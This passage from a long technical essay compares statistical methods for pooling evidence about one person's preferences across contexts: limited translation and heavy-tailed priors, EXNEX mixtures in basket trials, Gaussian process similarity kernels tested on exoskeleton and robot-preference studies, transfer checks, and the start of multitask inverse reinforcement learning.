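The limit made the prediction for Clemente almost exactly right and improved the one for Alvis, but it made the other five predictions it changed worse. The total squared error rose from 5.01 to about 5.8. A looser limit, which moved Clemente's prediction only to 0.334, reduced the total to about 4.5. With 18 players this could easily be luck, but it suggests that a mild limit needn't add much to the total error.

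A stricter limit on pooling gives unusual contexts more protection but makes estimates for ordinary ones less accurate. Koenker and Gu (2026), in *Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, measured this loss of accuracy in simulations where the noise was as large as the real differences. Ordinary pooling had an error of 0.50, compared with 1 without pooling. A limit designed for the possibility that 5 percent of cases don't follow the group's distribution raised the error to 0.53, and one designed for 40 percent raised it to 0.69. By their formula, the worst possible error for a single case is about 2.0 with the first limit and 1.15 with the second.

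A context usually involves several preferences, such as how much a person cares about price, time and comfort. *Multivariate limited translation hierarchical Bayes estimators* (Ghosh, Papageorgiou and Forrester, 2009) extends the method to this case. It takes a weighted average of the context's own estimates and the pooled ones, giving the pooled ones less weight once the context as a whole is far enough from the others. In an illustration with three quantities, giving up 10 percent of the average benefit was enough to make the error level off for outlying cases.

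### Priors that expect exceptions

The observer can get similar protection from a prior with heavier tails, which makes exceptional contexts less surprising. Pericchi and Pérez compare two such priors with a normal prior.

The logarithm of a *double-exponential* density falls in a straight line on each side of the centre, so $g$ is constant. Past a certain distance the pull stops growing, much as it does with limited translation. For a *Cauchy* distribution with scale $\gamma$,

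$$g(\theta)=\frac{2(\theta-\mu)}{\gamma^2+(\theta-\mu)^2}$$

which rises at first and then falls towards zero. A context that is far enough from the others keeps almost all of its own estimate.

An estimate may have to be very far from the others before a heavy-tailed prior protects it fully. The estimate for family visits, $38 with a standard error of $10, isn't extreme enough. If each prior puts half of all contexts within about $3.40 of $14, as the normal prior does here, the average of the possible values for family visits is $18.80 with the normal prior, $22.10 with the double-exponential and $25.00 with the Cauchy.

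Pericchi and Pérez applied these priors to the 18 players and used Efron and Morris's shrinkage as the benchmark. The table includes both plug-in (empirical Bayes) and full Bayes versions.

| Method | Prediction for Clemente | Mean squared error, all players |
|---|---|---|
| Early averages | 0.400 | 350% |
| Group average for everyone | 0.265 | 113% |
| Normal, plug-in | 0.290 | 100% |
| Double-exponential, plug-in | 0.304 | 99% |
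| Cauchy, plug-in | 0.314 | 95% |
| Normal, full Bayes | 0.282 | 100% |
| Double-exponential, full Bayes | 0.298 | 98% |
| Cauchy, full Bayes, prior on the scale | 0.291 | 93% |
| Cauchy, full Bayes, prior on the squared scale | 0.309 | 93% |

They conclude that heavy tails treat Clemente more fairly and reduce the total error. Their table supports this less than it seems to. The plug-in Cauchy model has a lower total error than the normal model only because it predicts Clemente better, and its squared error for the other 17 players is about 6 percent higher. One of the two most accurate models predicts 0.291 for Clemente, almost the same as the normal model's prediction, so its advantage comes from the other players.

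The heavier tails give a more realistic picture of the uncertainty. Only the three Cauchy models have 80 percent prediction intervals that include Clemente's 0.346. But the normal models did slightly better on two standard criteria for comparing models, so 18 early averages weren't enough to show which prior was right. The observer has to decide how heavy to make the tails mostly on other grounds, such as how often people have one very unusual context.

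### Caring more about exceptional contexts

Instead of changing the prior, the observer can count some errors more heavily than others. Ordinary squared error treats a $10 mistake in the same way wherever it occurs. Pericchi and Pérez multiply it by a weight $v(\theta)$ that grows as the true value moves away from the group's centre, which makes it costlier to miss an exceptional context. The best estimate is then

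$$\hat\theta=\frac{E[v(\theta)\,\theta\mid \text{data}]}{E[v(\theta)\mid \text{data}]}$$

Suppose the evidence leaves two possible values for family visits, $15 with probability 0.8 and $38 with probability 0.2. Minimizing expected squared error gives an estimate of $19.60. If errors count four times as much when the true value is $38, the two values get equal weight and the estimate rises to $26.50. Someone who thought the two values equally likely would get the same estimate using ordinary squared error.

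This equivalence is general because the estimate depends only on the product of the prior and the weight. If the weight is a Cauchy density divided by the normal prior, the estimate is exactly the one from a Cauchy prior. An observer who thinks exceptional contexts are rare but very important will therefore make the same estimates as one who thinks they are more common. If the person cares a great deal about getting family visits right, the observer can protect that context without assuming that unusual values are likely.

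### Letting a context stand outside the group

A heavy-tailed prior still describes all contexts with one distribution. The observer can also allow for two kinds of context, those that resemble the others and those that don't. Neuenschwander, Wandel and colleagues (2015), in *Robust exchangeability designs for early phase clinical trials with multiple strata*, proposed such a model, called *EXNEX* (exchangeability–nonexchangeability), for trials that test a treatment on several groups of patients. In its simplest form, the prior for each context is

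$$\theta_c \sim \pi\, N(\mu,\tau^2) + (1-\pi)\, N(m,\kappa^2)$$

With probability $\pi$, the context belongs to the group and shares evidence with it. Otherwise its value comes from a much wider distribution that has nothing to do with the other contexts. The observer doesn't have to decide which is true, because the data update the probability. Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials*, give the formula for a similar prior:

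$$\tilde\pi=\frac{\pi\, f_{\text{group}}(y)}{\pi\, f_{\text{group}}(y)+(1-\pi)\, f_{\text{wide}}(y)}$$

Here $f_{\text{group}}(y)$ and $f_{\text{wide}}(y)$ are the probability densities of the observed estimate under the two possibilities.

For family visits, we assume that the two possibilities are equally likely at first, and that the wide distribution is also centred on $14 but has a spread of $40.

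1. If the context belongs to the group, estimates vary around $14 with a variance of $5^2+10^2=125$. The density at $38 is 0.0036.
2. If it doesn't, the variance is $40^2+10^2=1{,}700$, and the density at $38 is 0.0082.
3. The probability that the context belongs to the group is $0.0036/(0.0036+0.0082)$, or about 30 percent.
4. The best estimate is $18.80 if it belongs and $36.60 if it doesn't. Weighting these by 30 and 70 percent gives about $31.

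So the mixture moves the estimate by $7, whereas ordinary pooling moves it by $19. If the estimate were $50, the probability of belonging would be 3 percent, and the mixture would give $47. If the estimate were $20, the probability would be 76 percent, and the mixture would give $16.

The $31, however, is the average of a distribution with two peaks, one near $19 and another near $37, and values around $27 are less likely than either. The distribution's standard deviation is about $12, compared with $10 for the context's own estimate. Weru and colleagues regard two clearly separate peaks as a sign that the analysis hasn't resolved the conflict between the two sources. An observer should report both possibilities and not just the average.

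Recognising an outsider also keeps it from distorting the estimates for the other contexts. In the example with estimates of $10, $14, $18 and $38, the $38 estimate raised the common mean to $20 and pulled the estimate for groceries up to $16.50. Without it, the mean is $14, and the other three estimates are so close together that they would all shrink to that value.

### How wide should the alternative be?

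Making the alternative distribution very wide weakens the protection, though it may seem safest because it appears to assume the least. A very wide distribution spreads its probability so thinly that values near $38 get almost none. With a spread of $400, the probability that family visits belong to the group rises from 30 to 78 percent, and the estimate falls to $23. With a spread of $4,000, the probability is 97 percent and the estimate is $19, which leaves almost no protection.

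Weru and colleagues call this *Lindley's paradox*. The usual advice in clinical trials is to make the alternative about as informative as a single observation. If the estimate of $38 came from 16 equally informative choices, one choice would have a standard error of $40, the spread used above.

*On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025) proves that the paradox comes from holding the prior probability fixed while the alternative widens, and that choosing the prior and the width together avoids it. With a spread of $400, lowering the prior odds of belonging from 1:1 to 1:10 brings the final probability back down to 26 percent. Few people would guess that such different-looking settings are nearly equivalent, so the observer should calculate some examples before choosing the spread or the prior odds.

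### Testing before pooling

A simpler approach is to test whether the context differs significantly from the others, and pool only if it doesn't. If family visits belong to the group, the estimate should fall within about $22 of $14 in 95 percent of cases. The actual difference is $24, so with a test at the 5 percent level the observer doesn't pool and keeps the estimate of $38. With a test at the 1 percent level, the observer pools and gets $18.80.

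This all-or-nothing choice makes the result very sensitive to small differences in the estimate. At the 5 percent level, an estimate of $35 becomes $18.20 but an estimate of $37 stays unchanged, so one or two extra choices could double the answer. The test also often fails to detect a real difference. If the true value for family visits is $38, the observer still pools 42 percent of the time.

The next table compares the methods when the observer knows that the group centres on $14 with a spread of $5. It shows the expected squared error for a context with a standard error of $10, relative to using that context's data alone. Values above 1 mean that pooling increases the error.

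| True value in the context | Ordinary pooling | Limit of $10 | Test at 5%, then pool | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $14 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| $24 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.01 | 0.69 |
| $34 | 2.60 | 1.51 | 2.24 | 1.38 |
| $44 | 5.80 | 1.92 | 2.06 | 1.58 |
| $64 | 16.04 | 2.00 | 1.03 | 1.08 |

The mixture does the least harm at $34 and $44, but it loses some accuracy when the context is typical. If every context belongs to the group, its error is on average about twice that of ordinary pooling.

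All four methods do harm when the true value is $34 or more. With the mixture and the test, the harm is greatest at moderate distances and then fades. Weru and colleagues report the same pattern for mixtures in clinical trials. A moderately unusual context conflicts with the others but is not different enough for the method to discard their evidence, whereas a very unusual one is easy to recognise.

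### Evidence from simulated trials

The most extensive comparisons of these methods come from *basket trials*, which test one drug on patients who have different diseases but share a genetic mutation. Each disease is a "basket". Like one person's contexts, the baskets are few and each has little data.

In *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials*, Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2023) simulated trials with five baskets of 13 patients each. In one set of 20,000 simulations, they drew each basket's true response rate at random, either from 0 to 15 percent (the drug doesn't work) or from 35 to 50 percent (it does).

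| Method | Wrongly declared effective | Correctly declared effective | All five conclusions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate analyses | 2.3% | 81.5% | 57.6% |
| Ordinary hierarchical model | 5.0% | 87.5% | 63.1% |
| Hierarchical model, sharing set by a test | 2.3% | 79.2% | 54.2% |
| EXNEX | 3.2% | 86.0% | 63.6% |
| EXNEX after strict screening | 2.7% | 83.9% | 61.2% |

EXNEX kept most of the ordinary model's ability to detect effective treatments and led to noticeably fewer false claims. The third method tests whether all the baskets are alike and uses the result to set how much information they share. If one basket is clearly different, this method stops nearly all sharing, even among the baskets that agree, and it did worse than separate analyses. The last method sets aside any basket whose observed response rate doesn't match any other basket's, then applies EXNEX to the rest.

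These averages don't show what happens when a single basket differs from the rest. Daniells and colleagues also simulated trials in which the drug worked in four baskets but not in the fifth. EXNEX wrongly declared the drug effective in the fifth basket 16.1 percent of the time, compared with 11.2 percent after strict screening. The target was 10 percent. The ordinary hierarchical model's error rate reached 42.1 percent in trials where the drug worked in some baskets but not others. EXNEX therefore reduces over-sharing considerably but doesn't eliminate it.

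Strict screening requires an exact match between observed rates, which is often impossible when baskets differ in size. In those trials, it therefore shared very little information and was hardly better than separate analyses at detecting effective treatments.

EXNEX can detect a very large difference from few observations. Wojciekowski (2026), in *Reproducing Parts of Neuenschwander et al. (2016)*, simulated four groups with true response rates of 10, 10, 10 and 50 percent. The last group had only 10 patients, but its average estimate was 46.7 percent. Its typical error was about 15 percentage points, slightly less than when those 10 patients were analysed alone. Few preferences are likely to differ as much between contexts as these response rates do between groups.

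### With little data, a different context looks like noise

None of these methods can make up for a lack of evidence from the context itself. Suppose family visits really are worth $38 an hour. With a standard error of $10, the mixture will still give them a better than even chance of belonging to the group 30 percent of the time. With a quarter as many choices, the standard error is $20 and this happens 59 percent of the time. With four times the original number, it happens only 2 percent of the time, but the context's own estimate is then accurate enough that the observer hardly needs the other contexts.

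Even an estimate of exactly $38 is weak evidence if its standard error is $20. The probability that the context belongs to the group is then 56 percent, higher than before the observer saw any data, and the mixture estimate is $23.

Daniells and colleagues found much the same in a real trial of the cancer drug vemurafenib. In one basket 8 of 20 patients responded, and in another none of 10 did. EXNEX started every basket with a 50 percent probability of belonging to the group. After the model was fitted to the data, the probabilities ranged from 36 to 50 percent, and the basket with no responses was still at 50. The data had barely changed the model's estimates of which baskets belonged together, so its results depended heavily on the starting probability.

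The observer also has to decide which contexts to group together. Efron describes a study that compared the brains of six dyslexic and six other children at 15,443 locations. Separate analyses of the two halves of the brain identified 281 locations that differed in the front half and none in the back. A combined analysis identified 198. Nobody had a scientific reason to divide the brain in half, and Efron leaves open which analysis is right. An observer who groups family visits with commuting will likewise get a different answer from one who groups them with birthdays and weddings, and the few choices about family visits may not show which grouping is better.

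### When to ask, and when to use a fixed rule

Asking the person directly can provide the missing evidence, and is most useful when the two explanations lead to different choices. Suppose a faster train to a family visit saves an hour and costs $25 more. The person should take it if an hour is worth $37 to them and not if it is worth $19. The mixture's average of $31 favours the faster train, but there is a 36 percent chance that this is the wrong choice.

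Under the mixture, knowing the true value before buying would be worth about $2.30 to the person on average, which may not justify interrupting them for one ticket. If they make the journey every month, the answer could be worth over $25 a year, and asking is clearly better. If the faster train cost only $5 more, it would be the better choice under both explanations, so the observer wouldn't need to ask. People's answers can be unreliable, so the observer should treat the reply as strong but not conclusive evidence about that context.

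The observer's prior knowledge can serve the same purpose. Efron and Morris knew from Clemente's previous seasons that he was exceptional, so they didn't have to infer it from 45 attempts. If someone has said that they never economise on family visits, the observer shouldn't start with even odds that family visits are like the other contexts.

Sometimes the observer can't ask the person, and a mistake would be serious. Efron (2010), in *Rejoinder*, notes that shrinkage as strong as Clemente's is harder to accept when the exceptional case is a drug and not a baseball player. He also considers relying only on direct evidence a luxury that has to be given up when there are thousands of cases. But one person has only a few contexts where a mistake would be serious, so the observer can treat those separately.

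When a context really is different, a fixed rule against borrowing from other contexts may be best. Kimura and Tamano (2026), in *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, explain that a trial that must strictly control false positives, however much the outside data differ, has to give those data zero weight. An observer who wanted a similar guarantee for someone's medical decisions would have to ignore how thrifty that person is about groceries.

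Kimura and Tamano avoid this conclusion by setting a limit in advance on how large the difference could be. An observer could do the same. If the observer knows the group's centre, and the value in a context can't differ from it by more than $R$, the weight on the centre that minimises the worst-case squared error is $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+R^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard error of the estimate from that context. With a standard error of $10, the weight is 50 percent if the largest possible difference is $10, but only 10 percent if it is $30. The limit has to come from knowledge of the person or of people like them, since a handful of choices in the new context can't establish it.

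## Can the similarity of two contexts set how much is shared?

The hierarchical model treats every pair of contexts as equally related. Before seeing any data, an observer who uses it expects someone's weekday commute to be as informative about a family visit as about a Saturday commute. But observers usually know that some contexts are more alike than others. They can measure how long a journey is, how much money is at stake or how many people a choice affects, and they may expect a person to want similar things where these measurements are close.

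### Correlation that falls with distance

A *Gaussian process* turns this expectation into a model. It is a probability distribution over functions, here the function $f(x,c)$ that gives the value of option $x$ in context $c$. The values at any set of points have a joint normal distribution, and a covariance function determines how closely the values at two points are related. Krause and Ong, in *Contextual Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, form this function by multiplying the similarity of the options by the similarity of the contexts:

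$$\text{Cov}[f(x,c),\,f(x',c')] = \sigma_f^2\; k_x(x,x')\; k_c(c,c'), \qquad k_c(c,c') = \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

The second formula is a common choice for $k_c$, and $k_x$ often has the same form. Here $d$ is the distance between the two contexts after each measured feature is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The *length scale* $\ell$ controls how quickly similarity decreases with distance.

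Because the two similarities are multiplied, both have to be high for one preference to be strong evidence about another. If someone loves very spicy food at dinner with four friends, that is good evidence that they would like fairly spicy food at dinner with five. It is weak evidence about mild food with the same friends, or about spicy food at a business lunch.

Suppose the value of an hour averages $20 across a person's contexts, with a standard deviation of $10, and the observer knows that it is exactly $38 in one context. With a length scale of 0.5, the predictions for other contexts are:

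| Distance from the known context | Correlation | Predicted value of an hour | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.88 | $35.9 | $4.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | $30.9 | $8.0 |
| 1 | 0.14 | $22.4 | $9.9 |

The hierarchical model would make the same prediction in all three rows. The contexts become unrelated (no pooling) as the length scale shrinks towards zero, and their correlations approach 1 (complete pooling) as it grows without limit.

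With noisy estimates $y$ from several contexts, the prediction for a new one is

$$\hat f = \mu + \mathbf{k}^\top(\mathbf{K}+\sigma^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-\mu)$$

where $\mathbf{k}$ holds the covariances between the new context and the observed ones, $\mathbf{K}$ holds the covariances among the observed ones, and $\sigma$ is the standard error. If one observed context is at distance 0.25 from the new one and another lies further along in the same direction, at distance 1, and both estimates have a standard error of $10, the nearer one gets a weight of 0.44 and the other practically none. The hierarchical model would weight them equally.

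Krause and Ong also describe adding the two similarities instead of multiplying them. For preferences, this amounts to complete pooling, because the part that depends on context raises or lowers every option in that context by the same amount and so cancels out when two options in the same context are compared.

### A test with exoskeletons

An exoskeleton is a motorised frame that helps its wearer move. The setting that feels best may depend on how fast the person is walking or how much they are lifting, and the wearer has to try each setting to judge it, so evidence is slow to collect. *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (Baek, Park and Kim, 2026) compares no pooling, complete pooling and sharing by distance on such data from the same people. Its distance-based model uses the product covariance with a length scale of 0.5 for contexts.

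They first ran simulations in which they controlled how smoothly preferences changed with context. Each simulated user's preferences combined a part that varied smoothly with a part drawn separately for each context. The share of the smooth part, which they call continuity, ranged from 0 to 1. The table shows how much better or worse sharing by distance did than no pooling, averaged over budgets of 5 to 50 trials per context. The first measure is the correlation between the estimated and true values of all the settings. The second is the true value of the recommended setting, on a scale from 0 to 1.

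| Continuity | Change in correlation | Change in value of recommended setting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.123 | −0.034 |
| 0.5 | 0.000 | +0.034 |
| 1 | +0.122 | +0.129 |

Sharing also did harm on both measures at a continuity of 0.25. These are direct measurements of negative transfer, which occurred because the model always assumed a correlation of 0.88 between neighbouring contexts. The true average was 0.94 at a continuity of 1 but only 0.24 at a continuity of 0. Sharing by distance still beat complete pooling at every level of continuity, so no pooling was the best method where preferences were unrelated.

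At a continuity of 0.5, sharing improved the recommendations without improving the overall estimates. An observer can find a good setting without knowing how much the person dislikes each of the bad ones. In these runs, each method also chose which settings to try next, so sharing may have led to more useful trials.

Estimating the length scale instead of fixing it might prevent some of this harm. But one person's contexts provide little evidence about the length scale, just as they provide little about the between-context variance. Three walking speeds, for example, give only three pairs to compare.

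### What happened with real users

Nine healthy adults took part, six in an ankle study and six in an elbow study, with three in both. In the ankle study, participants walked on a treadmill at 1.00, 1.25 and 1.50 metres per second and tried 101 settings at each speed. In the elbow study, participants lifted weights in five contexts that combined different loads with different amounts of tiring exercise beforehand, with 26 trials in each context. After each trial, they rated the setting as acceptable, ambiguous or unacceptable, and said whether they preferred it to the previous one.

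Baek and colleagues then gave each method only a few consecutive trials per context and measured how well it recovered a reference, which was their estimate of the person's preferences from all the trials in that context. They also tested how well each method predicted comparisons it had not seen. The results with five trials per context were:

| | No pooling | Complete pooling | Sharing by distance |
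|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle, correlation with reference | 0.644 | 0.644 | 0.720 |
| Elbow, correlation with reference | 0.476 | 0.392 | 0.526 |
| Ankle, probability given to actual answer | 42.7% | 42.3% | 44.5% |
| Elbow, probability given to actual answer | 36.1% | 37.4% | 36.6% |

The last two rows show the typical (geometric mean) probability that a method gave to the person's answer, converted from the study's prediction scores. The person could choose the current setting, the previous one or a tie, so blind guessing would score 33.3 percent.

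Sharing by distance recovered the references better than no pooling for all six people in each study. Without pooling, matching what sharing achieved with five trials per context would have taken about 7.9 trials per context for the ankle and 6.0 for the elbow. Sharing improved the prediction of answers much less, and for the elbow no method did much better than guessing.

Sharing may have helped less with the elbow because the contexts were further apart. The model assumed a correlation of 0.61 between neighbouring walking speeds. The elbow contexts varied in two features, and the highest assumed correlation between any two of them was 0.37, with most at 0.14 or less, so the model could share little information between them.

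With more elbow trials, the advantage reversed. Fitting each context separately, with no pooling, recovered the references better than sharing did from 16 trials per context onward, and at 20 trials it was ahead by 0.016. The reversal probably reflects how the references were made more than anything about the people. Baek and colleagues had also produced each reference by fitting one context at a time, and 20 trials are most of the 26 elbow trials behind it. As the number of trials grows, the no-pooling estimate therefore has to converge on the reference, whether or not the reference is right. Sharing predicted unseen answers better than no pooling did at every number of trials, including for the elbow.

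Sharing by distance had mixed results against complete pooling. With five trials, complete pooling predicted elbow answers slightly better but recovered the references much less accurately. Another test combined five trials in one context with all the person's data from the others. In that test, sharing by distance beat complete pooling by 0.205 for the elbow but by only 0.008 for the ankle, well within the margin of error.

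Ankle preferences may have changed less with speed than the model assumed. The correlation between a person's references fell by an average of 0.42 per unit of distance, while the model's assumed correlation falls more than twice as steeply between distances of 0.5 and 1. If preferences did change less than assumed, discarding the walking-speed labels would do little harm.

The participants were all in their mid-twenties. The researchers compared the methods on recorded trials, so nobody wore an exoskeleton that used the shared estimates. The less tiring elbow contexts always came first, so the order of testing could account for some of the apparent effect of fatigue.

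### Which features should count?

Speed is an obvious feature to measure for walking, but for most choices it is much less clear what to measure. A wedding and a funeral may have the same church, guests and formal clothes, but a guest who tells jokes at the wedding should probably not tell them at the funeral. A model that measured only location, dress and company would treat the two events as very similar.

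An extra feature can correct this. If the wedding and the funeral are at distance 0.25 on the physical features, their correlation in the model is 0.88. Adding a feature for the occasion, set to 0 for the wedding and 1 for the funeral, lowers the correlation to 0.12.

However, irrelevant features also reduce sharing. Suppose two contexts match in everything that matters to the person but differ by 0.5 on each of five features that don't. With the same length scale for every feature, the correlation falls to 0.08, and the observer pools almost no evidence. The observer therefore still has to decide which features matter, rather than include everything measurable. Giving each feature its own length scale would solve the problem in principle, but the observer would have to estimate all of them from a few contexts.

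The model also assumes that preferences change gradually, but some don't. *Modular Jump Gaussian Processes* (Flowers, Franck and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a wave that jumps by 10 at $x=50$ and drops back at $x=70$. The points 35 and 55 are equally far from $x=45$, so an ordinary Gaussian process treats them as equally informative about it, although only 35 is on the same side of the jump. The fitted curve slopes gently across the break and misses the wave. Similarly, someone might swear freely in front of colleagues until a client joins the call, even though the two contexts differ by only one on a scale that counts the people present.

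As a remedy, Flowers and colleagues propose sorting the observed values into a high and a low group, learning which regions belong to each, and adding the predicted group as another feature. This worked well with 100 points along a line. Four or five contexts from one person will rarely be enough to locate a jump, so the observer has to know about it beforehand or use a method that allows for exceptions, such as a mixture prior.

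### Who decides what is similar?

In the exoskeleton study, the researchers chose the features, as is usual when features are available. *Kernel Multi-task Learning using Task-specific Features* (2007), for example, describes a method that pools the data from all tasks and uses the supplied features to relate the tasks.

The data can also determine which contexts are similar. Bonilla, Chai and Williams (2007), in *Multi-task Gaussian Process Prediction*, estimate a free-form covariance between tasks, which treats two tasks as similar if their results have tended to vary together. An observer could learn from this that weddings and funerals are unrelated without measuring any features of either. But the estimated covariance has no entry for a context the observer has never seen, while measured features would let the observer compare it with known contexts immediately.

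Bonilla and colleagues also prove that, in their model, if the observations contain no noise and cover the same options in every task, the other tasks have no effect on the predictions for any one task. An observer who knew exactly how much someone liked the same ten meals at home and at work would learn nothing from the home ratings about an eleventh meal at work. Sharing therefore helps only when the evidence is noisy or when people have tried different things in different places.

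The people whose preferences are at stake can also judge similarity themselves. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) repeatedly asked users which two of three robot movements were most alike. Two movements that both keep a mug low and away from a laptop may look quite different, but a user who cares about spills will pair them. The researchers trained a set of features to match these judgements, then used them to learn individual preferences.

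Learning features from human judgements of similarity worked better than learning them without such judgements, but the improvement was much smaller with real users than in simulation. One reason was that people found the movements hard to analyse on a screen. Some also struggled to weigh one kind of similarity against another, which suggests that the question was too general. An observer should therefore ask how similar two contexts are for a particular choice, since a wedding and a funeral are alike when choosing shoes but very different when choosing a speech.

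Choices can also reveal how a person groups outcomes. In *Pure Risk*, Dillenberger and Lu (2026) imagine someone who values holidays in Rome at $3,000, New York at $2,950 and Barcelona at $2,800, and who is neutral about risks with money. A coin flip between Rome and Barcelona should then be worth $2,900, less than New York. But they prefer the coin flip, because they enjoy not knowing which city they will visit. They also value the Rockies at $3,000 and the Alps at $2,800, and a coin flip between these is worth exactly $2,900 to them. When it comes to risk, their mountain holidays belong with money and their city holidays form a separate group. An analyst who had grouped all holidays together would have missed this difference.

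Dillenberger and Lu give a test for such groups. Roughly, two outcomes belong to the same group if, for any third outcome, a person who is indifferent between two lotteries over the three outcomes stays indifferent when both lotteries are mixed with the third outcome in the same proportion. They suggest using the test to decide whether risk aversion measured in health insurance can predict investment choices. If the outcomes belong to different groups, the analyst should estimate risk aversion separately for each. The test comes from a theory, not an experiment, and applying it would require many precise judgements of indifference. It also sorts outcomes into groups without measuring how similar two groups are.

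### Teaching a robot when a feature matters

An observer can ask what the context changes, rather than whether two contexts are alike. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm that can pass over a kitchen stove when the stove is off but should keep away when it is hot. The owner values safety equally in both cases, but distance from the stove matters only when it is hot.

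Their model, in its linear form, gives each feature a fixed weight and lets the context reshape the feature itself:

$$R(s) = \sum_i \theta_i\, \phi'_i\big(\phi_i(s),\, s\big)$$

Here $s$ is the whole situation, including the stove's temperature, $\phi_i(s)$ is a basic feature such as distance from the stove, and $\theta_i$ is its weight. $\phi'_i$ is the *calibrated feature*. When the stove is off, it should have the same value at every distance. Dietrich and List's theory of reasons has a similar structure, but in their theory a property is either fully on or fully off, while a calibrated feature can change by degrees.

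Ordinary choices can't separate the two parts. An owner who cares twice as much about distance when the stove is hot would make the same choices whether the feature had become twice as important or the owner twice as cautious. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues therefore show people two situations and ask instead in which one the robot better respects a single feature, or whether it respects it equally in both. Someone who sees the arm near a cold stove and far from a cold stove can answer "equally", and the robot learns that distance doesn't matter when the stove is cold.

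The test used simulated users whose preferences followed the model. When context affected all three features, the users first answered 300 questions used to learn the features, and then five about a new preference. In a cup-carrying task, the robot ranked 80.7 percent of pairs of situations correctly. The best competing method, which learned a shared representation from several preferences with the same number of questions, ranked 71.4 percent correctly. In a task with kitchen utensils, the gap was only 4 percentage points.

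In a 12-person study, each participant taught a robot how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, and how a stove's heat should affect the robot's distance from the stove. They answered 100 questions about each feature. They then inspected four unlabelled models and rated how well each captured what they wanted, on a scale from 4 to 28.

| Answers used for training | Average rating |
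|---|---|
| 0 | 12.3 |
| 25 | 19.4 |
| 50 | 22.3 |
| 100 | 22.7 |

People could evidently teach the robot something they recognised as their own preference, and 50 answers worked nearly as well as 100. But they judged maps of the learned feature and didn't see the robot act on it in a new task. The researchers also told them which part of the context to think about, so the study doesn't show that a robot could discover that part on its own.

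People's preferences varied a good deal. Seven of the 12 gave roughly the same general rule, that the hand should stay further from a hotter stove. One of the others wanted the hand outside a fixed circle around the stove whatever the context. Another wanted it further from a hotter stove except when it was holding a spatula, an exception that depends on a feature that wasn't in the question. A designer who fixed the list of relevant features in advance could easily leave out one that matters to a particular person.

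The method also assumes that the underlying preference stays the same. Someone who wants the robot to be careful when children are in the kitchen and quick when no one else is there may weigh safety against speed differently in the two cases. Recalibrating the stove feature could reproduce some of that behaviour, but it would treat a change in what the person wants as a change in the stove's importance.

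### Predicting a context that the model has not seen

Whoever chooses the features, an observer can check whether they help by leaving out a whole context:

1. Set aside all the evidence from one context.
2. Fit each model to the remaining contexts, including one that shares equally between all of them and one that pools completely.
3. Predict the person's choices in the missing context and record the error.
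4. Repeat with each of the other contexts.

If sharing by distance predicts no better than equal sharing, the features used to measure distance are not worth including. This check is stricter than predicting unseen choices in familiar contexts. Baek and colleagues always included at least two trials from the context they were predicting, so their results show that sharing helps when some direct evidence is available, but not how well it would work at an entirely new walking speed.

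*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) defines measures for this kind of test. A model's *transfer error* is its error in a new domain after being fitted to other domains. Its *transfer deterioration* is that error divided by the error of the same model fitted to the new domain itself. A value of 1 means that direct evidence would not reduce the error, and a value of 3 means that the error is three times as large as it would be with direct evidence.

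They applied the test to models that predict how much people would accept in place of a lottery. Each domain was a different group of people, so the results concern transfer between populations, not between one person's contexts. Within a group, flexible machine-learning methods slightly outperformed standard economic models in most cases. Across groups, the economic models were more reliable. The error of cumulative prospect theory, a standard model of risky choice, was mostly between 1.02 and 2.62 times the lowest error achievable in the new group. For a random forest, a flexible method that averages many decision trees, the range was 1.02 to 6.42.

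The difference arose mainly because the groups had seen different lotteries. When Andrews and colleagues used only groups that had faced the same lotteries, all the methods transferred about equally well. Someone observing a single person should expect the same difficulty, since people rarely face the same options at work as at home. A model chosen because it predicts familiar contexts best may therefore be the wrong one for a new context.

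*Contextual Preference Distribution Learning* (Hudson, Charlin and Frejinger, 2026) tests predictions in unseen contexts. Its model uses features of a road network to predict how drivers' preferences between routes are distributed, and it outperformed four alternatives. But the drivers were simulated, and a single rule connected features to preferences in every context, including the new ones. The test shows that the method can learn such a rule when one exists, but not whether real drivers follow one.

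The result of the check also depends on which context is missing. Suppose three walking speeds are placed at 0, 0.5 and 1, with a length scale of 0.5. Under the model, knowing the preferences at two speeds perfectly would explain 65 percent of the variance at the third if it is the middle speed, but only 45 percent if it is at either end. Predicting well between known contexts is therefore weak evidence that the model will predict well beyond them.

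Predicting every known context correctly gives limited reassurance when there are few of them. If four known contexts and a fifth are exchangeable, the fifth has a one in five chance of being the hardest to predict. The real chance may well be higher, because the contexts missing from someone's record are often ones they avoid.

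## How do machines learn several objectives from one person's behaviour?

Sharing by similarity requires a description of each context, and records of behaviour often lack one. A camera might film someone in their kitchen on fifty evenings without showing whether they were cooking for themselves or for guests. An observer who knows which recordings belong together can fit a hierarchical model. Otherwise, the observer has to infer from the behaviour how many objectives the person has and which one they were pursuing in each recording.

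Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning began working on both problems around 2011. Language model developers now face similar problems because their data seldom show what an annotator had in mind when comparing two responses.

### Learning a prior from several tasks

An early hierarchical model for behaviour that unfolds over many steps comes from Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*. The observer has a demonstration of each task, meaning a recorded sequence of situations and actions. Each task has its own reward function, drawn from a common distribution that the observer also has to estimate. In situation $s$, the agent takes action $a$ with probability

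$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(c\,Q(s,a)\big)}{\sum_b \exp\big(c\,Q(s,b)\big)}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the future reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ now and acts as well as possible afterwards. This is the logit model applied to actions, and $c$ is the inverse of the choice noise. The simplest way to fit the model is by trial and error:

1. Draw a possible common distribution from the observer's prior.
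2. Draw a reward function and a value of $c$ for each task.
3. Calculate how probable the agent's recorded actions are under each task's reward function.
4. Multiply these probabilities together to get a weight for the whole draw.
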